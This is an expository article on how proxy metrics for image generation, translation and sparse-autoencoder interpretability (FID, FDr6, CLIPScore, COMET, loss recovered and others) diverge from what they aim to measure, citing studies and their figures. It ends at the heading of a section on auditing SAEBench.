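By 2026, FID on ImageNet could no longer be interpreted as a measure of realism. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set with its training set and obtained an FID of 1.68, part of which is due to sampling error. Eight of the earlier generators in the paper's main comparison scored below 1.5, and one called BAR-L scored 1.01. According to FID, these generators' images were closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were.

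Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to compare pairs of image grids, each with nine pictures of the same ImageNet class, and choose the one with higher visual fidelity. Participants could also declare a tie, and did not know where the images came from. They cast 2,929 valid votes, some comparing generated images with real ones and others comparing generators before and after extra training. Overall, they preferred real images to those from each of the three generators tested against them. The generator that came closest had an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the real images.

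To find the differences that Inception misses, Yang and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance with six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Their training tasks varied. MAE, for instance, learned to fill in hidden parts of images, while SigLIP2 and CLIP learned to match images with text. Distances from different networks have very different scales, so each one is divided by the distance that real validation images receive from the same network:

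FDr = FD(generated, training set) / FD(validation set, training set)

FDr6 is the average of the six ratios, and real validation images score exactly 1. The generator RAE-XL has an FID of 1.16. Its ratios are 0.69 with Inception, 1.79 with ConvNeXt-v2, 2.11 with DINOv2, 3.30 with MAE, 3.79 with SigLIP2 and 7.87 with CLIP, so its FDr6 is 3.26. Inception is the only network with a ratio below 1, which means its features put the generated images closer to the training set than the real validation images are.

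FDr6 can also reverse FID's ranking. The one-step generator Drift-L has a better FID than PixNerd-XL (1.43 versus 2.10) but a much worse FDr6 (10.51 versus 5.01).

The Fréchet distance used here is squared, so a ratio of 2 means that generated images are about 1.4 times as far from the training set as real validation images are. That distance is measured in a network's feature space, which may not match human perception. Yang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they interpret a ratio of 2 as a doubling of perceptual distance. The simple average also gives more influence to networks with large ratios, and CLIP alone contributes 40% of RAE-XL's score. Yang and colleagues present FDr6 as more robust than FID but not as a replacement for human evaluation, and they note that its Fréchet formula still compares only means and covariances.

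### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

FDr6 came out of a project that aimed to train generators on the Fréchet distance itself. Earlier attempts had struggled because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step typically uses at most about a thousand. When Yang and colleagues estimated the distance from batches of 1,024 images, training worsened FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

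Their method, FD-loss, keeps running averages of the generated features and of their products, from which it calculates the mean and covariance. Each new batch updates the averages slightly. For the mean, the update is

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × batch average

The method computes the Fréchet distance from the updated averages, but adjusts the generator only through the current batch. The estimate therefore uses many recent images, while each step takes about as much computation as processing one batch.

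This made it possible to train copies of one generator, the one-step image generator pMF-B, on different networks' features and compare the results. Lower is better in every column of the table. No copy was trained on CLIP features, so the last column evaluates the copies with a network that wasn't used to train any of them.

| Features used in the extra training | FID | FDr6 | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
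| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but barely changed the CLIP ratio. Training on SigLIP2 features more than doubled FID and halved the CLIP ratio. FDr6 is less independent than it looks here because it includes the network that supplied the training signal. SigLIP2 training lowered FDr6 by 7.85 points, about 4.6 of which came from the SigLIP2 ratio.

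Yang and colleagues report that the Inception-only copy, with an FID of 0.81, looked better than the original but not as good as copies trained on newer networks, which generated objects with better structure despite a much higher FID. This is their own visual judgement, since their human study did not include the Inception-only copy.

Results from the three JiT models are further evidence against relying on Inception alone. These models normally need many steps to make an image, but Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to turn them into one-step generators. Training on Inception features improved FID at every model size, to between 0.72 and 0.76, but FDr6 was worse than for the original multi-step versions. For the smallest model, FDr6 rose from 15.65 to 22.48. Training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together improved both metrics at every size.

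In a stress test, the researchers optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting pMF-B model had an FID of 2.09, better than the original's 3.31, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr6 rose to 50.66.

Optimising a proxy nevertheless improved the target in the main experiment. In all three model families tested, people preferred the models trained on the combined features to the originals. This is good evidence that FD-loss is useful for training, but it doesn't help to choose between FID and FDr6, since the trained models scored better on both. The two metrics gave different results on whether the best generators had overtaken real photographs, and people's votes on that comparison supported FDr6. Three generators are too few to establish how well FDr6 tracks people's preferences in general.

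### Whether a better extractor solves the problem

One response to these findings is to keep the Fréchet distance but replace Inception with a network whose features better match human judgments. Stein and colleagues compared such networks in 2023 on several image datasets, using large human studies. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) report in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* that DINOv2 performed best in that study for almost every metric.

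Ristori and colleagues use the same benchmark in their comparison. In its human test, people see one image at a time and decide whether it is real. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so it is higher for more convincing generators. A useful Fréchet distance should fall as the error rate rises, giving a correlation near −1.

| Dataset | Generators | DINOv2 | SimCLRv2 | Inception-v3 |
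|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.76 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 7 | −0.93 | −0.54 | −0.15 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 9 | −0.50 | 0.19 | −0.61 |

DINOv2 is much better than Inception on ImageNet and bedrooms. On ImageNet, Inception's correlation has the wrong sign, though with 11 generators a value of 0.37 could easily be due to chance. On faces, neither network has a statistically significant correlation, so the small difference between them is little evidence that either is better. Like DINOv2, SimCLRv2 learned without human labels, but it performs poorly on most datasets, so avoiding ImageNet labels is not enough to make a good extractor.

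Even with the same features, the distance formula affects how well a metric agrees with people. When Ristori and colleagues replaced the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features with a kernel distance, agreement strengthened on faces, from −0.50 to −0.79, but weakened on ImageNet, from −0.76 to −0.46. CMMD, which uses a kernel distance on CLIP features, reached −0.98 on bedrooms but only −0.20 on faces.

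Even a perfect extractor might not reach a correlation of −1 in this test, because the test compares the Fréchet distance only with realism, and the distance is also meant to capture variety. A generator that repeated a single flawless image would fool people every time, but the distance should still penalise it.

Ristori and colleagues argue that features should come from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, since recognition networks may suppress the small irregularities that reveal an image is generated. They trained such a classifier for each generator and used its features in the Fréchet formula. The correlations were −0.83 on CIFAR-10, −0.32 on ImageNet, −0.77 on bedrooms and −0.49 on faces, none of them better than DINOv2's. The more relevant training task did not make up for DINOv2's much larger training set. The metric they propose combines each classifier's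 accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affect its decisions. It had significant correlations on all four datasets, between −0.69 and −0.96, but DINOv2 still did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Jia and colleagues, who also propose a rival metric, found that using DINO features in FID improved its agreement with human scores on one image collection but not on another. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. Across six generators in the AGIQA dataset, FID scored 0.77 and the DINO version 0.66. Across nine generators and a set of real images in HPDv3, FID scored 0.65 and the DINO version 0.78. The AGIQA result is weak evidence against DINO because, with only six generators, a few changes in rank can account for the difference. Neither result suggests that one extractor is reliably better.

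X-rays and scans look little like the photographs in ImageNet, so an extractor trained on medical images seems likely to suit them better. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, using 16 StyleGAN2 models trained on chest X-rays, liver CT scans, and MRI scans of the brain and heart. For each dataset, they trained one model without augmentation and three with different augmentation methods, which alter training images to make better use of limited data. They computed Fréchet distances with seven extractors trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

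The extractors trained on RadImageNet, a set of medical images, agreed with human experts less than those trained on ImageNet did. On liver scans, specialists mistook 34% of the images from a model trained with DiffAugment for real ones, compared with 10% to 24% for the other three models. All seven ImageNet extractors ranked the DiffAugment model first. Three of the four RadImageNet extractors ranked it last and the other ranked it third, although RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans. On chest X-rays, all seven ImageNet extractors ranked the four models in the same order as a panel of three radiologists. RadImageNet's Inception network ranked the model trained without augmentation first, even though a thoracic radiologist had noticed obviously distorted anatomy in several of that model's images.

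The human evidence in this study is limited. Five specialists judged ten generated images from each model, so each percentage above is based on 50 answers. On chest X-rays, they mistook generated images for real ones 48% of the time both with DiffAugment and without augmentation, which does not match the radiologists' ranking. The paper also describes as significant a correlation of 0.475 between one ImageNet extractor's distances and the specialists' realism ratings, but the p-value is .064, above the study's threshold of .05. The results show that medical training data does not guarantee a better extractor, but not that ImageNet extractors are generally reliable for medical images.

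Woodland and colleagues suggest that a network trained to detect disease may concentrate on small regions and miss faults elsewhere in the image. Such a network is still trained for recognition, even though its training images come from the right field. Some developers train a private feature extractor on the same data as their generator. Woodland and colleagues advise against this because it lets developers shape the metric used to evaluate their own work, and outsiders cannot check that metric.

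## Similarity scores for single outputs

FID needs thousands of images, so evaluators can't use it to decide whether one picture matches its prompt or whether one translation is accurate. For these decisions they use metrics that score each output separately. Many such metrics compute an embedding of the output and an embedding of something it should resemble, such as the prompt or a human translation, and then measure how similar the two are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

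cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### CLIPScore, BERTScore and LPIPS

CLIPScore compares an image with a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced it to evaluate automatically written captions, and evaluators now also use it to check generated images against their prompts. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which in the version used here each produce a list of 512 numbers. Training raised the cosine between each image and its own caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs. For a caption embedding c and an image embedding v, the score is

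CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, because the cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed ran from about 0 to 0.4.

BERTScore compares a text with a reference text written by a person. Older metrics such as BLEU count shared words and phrases, which penalises paraphrase. In an example from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead gives every token (a word or part of a word) an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, a procedure called greedy matching:

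Recall R = average, over reference tokens, of the highest cosine with any output token

Precision P = average, over output tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall falls when the output omits something in the reference, and precision falls when it adds something. Suppose the reference is "the dose is 5 mg" and the output is "the dose is 50 mg". If the four shared words match with a cosine of 1 and the two numbers with 0.9 (invented values), then recall, precision and F1 are all 4.9/5, or 0.98. A correct paraphrase whose words match at 0.93 on average would score lower than the wrong dose. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. If the number counted four times as much as each of the other words, the wrong dose would score 0.95, still above the paraphrase.

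LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images look, so lower is better. The evaluator runs both images through a classifier and compares their activations at several layers:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗₕ𝓌 − F⁰ₗₕ𝓌)‖²

F and F⁰ are the normalised activations of the two images at layer l and position (h, 𝓌), and HₗWₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights wₗ multiply each feature separately (⊙), and the metric's developers fitted them to human judgements of which images look more alike. LPIPS subtracts the activations at each position before averaging, whereas Inception's pooling averages each feature across positions first. If a feature rises by 1 at one position of an 8 × 8 grid and falls by 1 at another, the pooled average doesn't change, but LPIPS with a weight of 1 rises by 2/64, or about 0.03.

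*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, found that network features matched human judgements of similarity far better than earlier formulas. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which agreement with people could fall as the classifier supplying the features became more accurate. LPIPS also needs an original image to compare with. It suits tasks such as checking whether an edit has preserved the rest of a photograph, but it would penalise a good new picture of the same subject.

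### How COMET differs

CLIPScore and BERTScore apply a fixed formula to embeddings from networks that were not trained to judge quality. COMET, a translation metric, learns its scoring rule from human ratings. It uses the multilingual language model XLM-R to produce one embedding each for the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation. It then combines the three embeddings into a single vector, which its final layers convert into a predicted rating. CometKiwi, the translation metric that Gehrmann tested on a reward-model benchmark, works without a reference.

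COMET is trained on ratings, so it can learn that a missing clause matters more than an unusual synonym, a difference that plain cosine similarity does not capture. But it can learn this only from the errors in its training data and the scores raters gave them.

### The astronaut and the horse

A difference that a person would notice at once can have almost no effect on a cosine. Suppose an embedding has three entries: the amount of horse, the amount of astronaut, and which of the two is on top (positive for the astronaut, negative for the horse). A picture of an astronaut riding a horse has the embedding (5, 4, 0.5), and the caption "a horse riding an astronaut" has the embedding (5, 4, −0.5). Their cosine is about 0.99, while a caption with the same embedding as the picture would score 1. These vectors are invented, and real cosines between images and captions are much lower.

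| Caption | Invented embedding | Cosine with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| an astronaut on a horse | (5, 5, 0.5) | 0.994 |
| a horse on an astronaut | (5, 5, −0.5) | 0.983 |
| a horse in a field | (5, 0, 0) | 0.779 |

Leaving out the astronaut lowers the cosine about twenty times as much as swapping who rides whom. The penalty for the swap is so small that an irrelevant tendency in the text network can reverse the ranking. For example, if the network gives slightly more weight to whichever noun comes first, the first two captions might become (4, 5, 0.5) and (5, 4, −0.5). Because the horse takes up more of the picture, the wrong caption then scores higher, 0.988 to 0.976.

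Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested CLIP and three similar models on real photographs. In one test, the models chose between a correct caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the same caption with the nouns swapped. Another test swapped adjectives, as in "the open cat and the crouched door". The tests contained more than 50,000 cases in total. Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP chose the correct caption in 56% of cases for spatial relations, 61% for verbs and 62% for adjectives. BLIP reached 88% on adjectives but only 56% on verbs, and Flava scored 25% on relations, well below chance.

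Many of the wrong captions are absurd, so a model could reject some of them without looking at the picture. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a model understands arrangement. Low scores are more informative, since the models that got them failed even with this advantage.

CLIPScore does much better when the words change. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions, one true and one with a single noun swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. It is fairly good at detecting what a picture contains, but much worse at detecting how the contents are arranged. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes this weakness to the comparison between image and text embeddings, not to either embedding alone. If so, the text embedding may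 record who is riding whom even though its cosine similarity with the image embedding doesn't reflect it.

### Wrong numbers and names

COMET has a similar weakness with numbers and names. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used COMET to choose among 100 candidate translations of each sentence. The chosen translations often contained a wrong year or a misspelt name, although most of the candidates had it right.

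To measure the effect, they made small changes to good translations between English and German and recorded the average fall in score. In one version of the test, COMET compared each translation with the 100 machine-made candidates. In the other, it compared each translation with two human references, which is closer to its normal use.

| Change | Fall against machine candidates | Fall against human references |
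|---|---|---|
| Number altered | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name altered | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Ordinary noun altered | 0.232 | 0.360 |
| Whole sentence replaced by an unrelated one | 1.42 | 1.98 |

The averages for nouns include added and deleted letters, which usually produce a non-word, whereas changing a digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole word is a fairer comparison. In translations from German, measured against the machine candidates, this lowered the COMET score by 0.064 for a number, 0.122 for a name and 0.320 for a noun, so the gap remains. Replacing one correct human translation with another changed the score by an average of 0.111, up or down, which is more than the effect of a wrong number.

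This explains why COMET can pass one test for number errors and fail another. In a 2021 WMT test, it mostly scored a correct translation higher than a copy with different numbers. When two translations are otherwise identical, even a tiny penalty ranks them correctly. Translations from two real systems also differ in wording, which can easily change the score by more than 0.037.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to fix the fault by retraining COMET on its 640,000 original examples plus about 61,000 altered translations. They gave the altered translations lower ratings, and the largest reduction made COMET more sensitive to several kinds of number and name errors than to errors in nouns. Exchanging one digit for another still lowered the score too little. On average, the retrained versions' correlation with human ratings of whole systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's. A standard validation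 study would hardly have distinguished the versions, although their sensitivity to wrong numbers differed considerably.

### Why training leaves these gaps

These faults probably all arise because the training data rarely contained pairs that differed only in the neglected detail, so a network could ignore that detail and still do almost as well in training.

CLIP's training shows how this works. For each image, the network has to pick out the right caption from a batch of captions, and its loss (the error that training reduces) is

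loss = −log [ exp(s · cos(right caption)) / Σ exp(s · cos(each caption in the batch)) ]

where s is a scaling factor. Take the first set of invented cosines, and let s be 50. If the only other caption in the batch is "a horse in a field", the loss is about 0.00002, so training has almost nothing left to correct. If the other caption is "a horse on an astronaut", the loss is 0.46, and the network has a strong reason to enlarge the third entry. But a batch of captions from the web will hardly ever contain both versions.

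Yuksekgonul and colleagues found direct evidence that this task doesn't require word order. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test sets, most models were only slightly worse at matching images with captions. Cutting the images into pieces and rearranging them also had little effect. The explanation based on CLIP's training remains a hypothesis, but it gained support when the researchers added similar images and reordered captions to the training batches and models became significantly better at order and relations.

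Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that COMET is weak at detecting number and name errors because these are too rare in the rated translations it was trained on. If that were the only cause, retraining should have removed the weakness, but it did so only in part. They suspect that XLM-R had already learned very similar embeddings for different numbers and for rare words such as names, which later training struggles to separate. Raters may also have failed to lower their scores for some wrong numbers, in which case COMET would have learned to do the same.

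### Whether newer metrics have repaired the faults

VQAScore, which *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes, replaces the cosine with a question. The evaluator gives an image to a model that can answer questions about pictures and takes the probability of one answer:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show 'an astronaut on a horse'? Please answer yes or no.")

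CLIP reduces the caption to 512 numbers before comparing it with any image. A question-answering model receives the image and the full caption together, so it can in principle check who is on top. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) tested VQAScore by generating several images for each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from nine images significantly raised people's ratings of how well the image matched the prompt, and VQAScore raised them more than other scoring methods, including CLIPScore. This is good evidence that VQAScore is better for selecting images, but weaker evidence about word order, because a chosen image could match its prompt better in any respect, including having all the right objects.

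Researchers have added the newer metrics without dropping the old ones. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) reports a CLIP score as a basic check of whether images match their prompts. It also reports VQAScore and another model's judgement of the match, because CLIP often misses fine details.

Translation metrics have improved unevenly. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, built 1,850 pairs of Greek translations that differed in a single error. The 2022 version of CometKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 94.5% of pairs, compared with 89.3% for the best of five general embedding models. It did much better than the general models on errors of tense and pronoun reference, but it was markedly less sensitive to wrong dates and times. The general models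 also did better on wrong numbers, although they weren't trained to judge translations. These rates count any higher score for the correct translation, however small the margin, so a high rate doesn't show that an error lowers the score by much.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tests newer metrics, including XCOMET and MetricX-24, which are trained on ratings, and GEMBA, which prompts a general language model for a score. All three reliably detected wrongly translated words that COMET missed. None of the metrics reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title or rank, which might turn one kind of official into another.

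Some metrics even gave higher scores to worse translations of social media posts. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), the average human score fell from 2.33 for translations without errors to 0.29 for those with severe errors, while the average score rose by 7.0% for CometKiwi, 8.6% for BERTScore and 30.8% for XCOMET. The paper attributes this to literal translation, which stays close to the words of the post but loses its meaning, especially where the meaning depends on culture. The comparison groups translations by error severity instead of changing one detail at a time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Even so, these scores seem unsuitable for finding the worst translations of such posts.

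A later version of a metric isn't always better. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in *ACES*, compared the 2022 and 2023 versions of several metrics on 68 kinds of translation problem and found that the changes in performance varied widely. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, BERTScore and two other reference-based metrics, none of them trained on ratings, ranked above trained metrics that had recently been strong at scoring individual passages. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, call this result surprising and say that it needs more analysis. Large language models were best at the easier task of ranking whole systems.

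### Where the scores remain useful

All these metrics are more dependable when the outputs differ greatly in quality. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with people's choices between two captions for the same image. When both captions were written by people but one was wrong, CLIPScore matched the majority's choice 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it did so 56.5% of the time, little better than chance. That low figure is partly due to the test, because the raters saw a reference caption instead of the image, and even the best metric reached only 65.4%. A developer can use CLIPScore to discard images unrelated to the prompt, but not to choose between two good ones. COMET is similarly good at catching translations of the wrong sentence. In Amrhein and Sennrich's test, such an error lowered its score by nearly 2 points.

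For details that a similarity score neglects, adding a separate check often works better than improving the embedding. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, found error rates of up to 20% when an 8-billion-parameter model translated numbers with large units such as "million", so newer systems can have this problem too. A simple program can compare the digits in a translation with those in the source. Amrhein and Sennrich used one, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the numbers it examined, for example when "3 pm" had correctly become "15:00".

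A competition on translating names took a similar approach. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), one team's account, explains that the organisers combined COMET with the share of names translated correctly, using a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). A system with a COMET score of 0.90 that translated only 30% of names correctly would receive 0.45. The team's three approaches had similar COMET scores, but the share of correct names showed which translated names better.

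## Metrics for sparse autoencoders in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, also rely on proxy metrics. When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of activations. A single entry is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

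For a list of activations x, the autoencoder's encoder computes a coefficient z for every direction d, with most coefficients equal to zero. Its decoder then adds up the active directions to reconstruct x:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Researchers call each entry of the dictionary a latent. In the standard design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the use of many latents. Other designs cap the number of active latents directly.

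Sparse autoencoders rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. If this is true, a good autoencoder might find one latent for sentiment and another for legal language, and researchers could inspect or change each one separately.

The target property is whether the latents match the features the model uses. Evaluators can check image and translation metrics against human ratings, but nobody can look at a list of activations and see which features the model was using. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), which presents a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, explains that researchers use proxies because they have no correct labels for these features.

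### The proxies

The most common proxies, L0 and reconstruction error, are close to the training objective. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Researchers often report reconstruction error as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activations. They usually compare designs by reconstruction quality at a given L0.

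Rewarding sparsity can favour the wrong features. Suppose a model has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig", and activates both on text about pigs. A correct dictionary needs two active latents to represent this. A dictionary with one latent for "mammal except pig" and another for the sum of both directions needs only one, and reconstructs the activations equally well. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues also describe an infinitely large dictionary that reconstructs everything perfectly with one active latent per input (an L0 of 1) but explains nothing.

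Loss recovered measures how well the model still works when researchers replace its activations with the reconstruction:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when researchers set the activations to zero. Suppose these losses are 3.0, 3.35 and 10.0 nats (a unit of prediction error). The score is (3.35 − 10) / (3.0 − 10), or 95%. Yet the model does an average of 0.35 nats worse per token, which cuts the probability it gives to the correct token by about 30%. The score is high because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. If H₀ were 14, the same reconstruction would score 97%.

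The remaining proxies test individual latents or small groups:

- **Automated interpretability.** A language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** Researchers choose a concept, find the few latents whose activity differs most between examples with and without it, and train a simple classifier on those latents. High accuracy with one latent suggests that the latent matches the concept.
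- **Causal editing.** In a test called RAVEL, researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

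Researchers can check a proxy directly on artificial data, where they choose the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated data in which about 20 were active at once. They trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and L0.

When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovering them was possible. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7%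 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

These features were independent of each other, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with related features, using two sparsity settings for each design. They present the results as confirmation that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. One autoencoder did explain 89% of the variance even though the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.49. But explained variance ranked the eight autoencoders in the same order as recovery did, except for one neighbouring pair.

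### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers can compare an autoencoder trained on a real language model with one trained on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they replaced each word's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise each time the word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

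A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted words activated the latents. For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart for the smallest models.

A random network can produce such scores because it still gives the same word a similar representation each time. In one untrained model, a latent responded to "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, academic papers or a vehicle's documents. Such a latent is easy to describe, although the model has learned nothing about papers.

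Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones. A wide spread alone proves little, since the noise control also had one. But only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

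### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. One baseline kept the directions at their random starting values throughout training. Another did the same with the encoder weights, so chance determined what each latent responded to. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

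In the paper's summary, these baselines score 0.87 on interpretability (against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders), 0.69 on sparse probing (against 0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (against 0.72). The probing score comes from fixed directions and the editing score from the soft-frozen version. The table gives fuller results for one design on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents. All the directions in the table started from the same kind of random values, whereas the 0.69 in the summary comes from starting directions chosen to resemble real activations.

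| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions within cosine 0.80 of start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions within cosine 0.90 of start | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Directions within cosine 0.95 of start | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Directions fixed | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

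Probing is the least sensitive to the restrictions. The dictionary has 73,728 latents, and the test picks the one that best fits each concept, so some will fit by chance.

The evidence against causal editing is weaker than the summary suggests. With fixed directions, the score was only 0.06 above the 0.5 expected from an edit that did nothing, while the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above it. The soft-frozen version matched full training, but its directions were not entirely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, fixed directions came much closer to full training, scoring about 0.49 against 0.51 to 0.53, but even the trained autoencoders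 did little better there than no edit.

The interpretability result also depends on which part is random. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 in the detailed results, but its encoder could still learn when each latent should be active, and the test is based on those activations. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The baseline therefore shows that latents can score well with nearly random directions, but not that random activation patterns score as well as learned ones.

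Across all models and designs in the main comparison, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 tests of probing and editing, and in all 30 tests of explained variance. Each test used only three runs per autoencoder, so the 19 nonsignificant gaps are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

### What an equal score shows

If random and trained autoencoders are equally likely to score 0.9, a score of 0.9 is not evidence for or against learning. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that an autoencoder had found real features should still think so after seeing the score. A trained autoencoder may have found real features that the metric fails to distinguish from random ones.

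Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what trained models learn, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of autoencoders. Even a random transformer has some structure, such as consistent representations of words. An autoencoder that finds this structure has described the network correctly, but its score is not evidence of learned computation.

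Heap and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons that favoured trained models. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. In a 2024 study, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ from language because useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare, whereas most words and topics appear in only a small share of texts. These studies show that the proxies can sometimes detect learning, so researchers need to run the baseline in each new setting.

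Another reply is that several latents may represent a concept together, in which case tests of single latents are too strict. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five latents. Full training beat the best baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%, which they consider small. They add that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents worked only in groups would undermine those uses. Still, in five of the six settings, the relative gap was wider with five latents than with one, which gives the reply some support.

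### The audit of SAEBench

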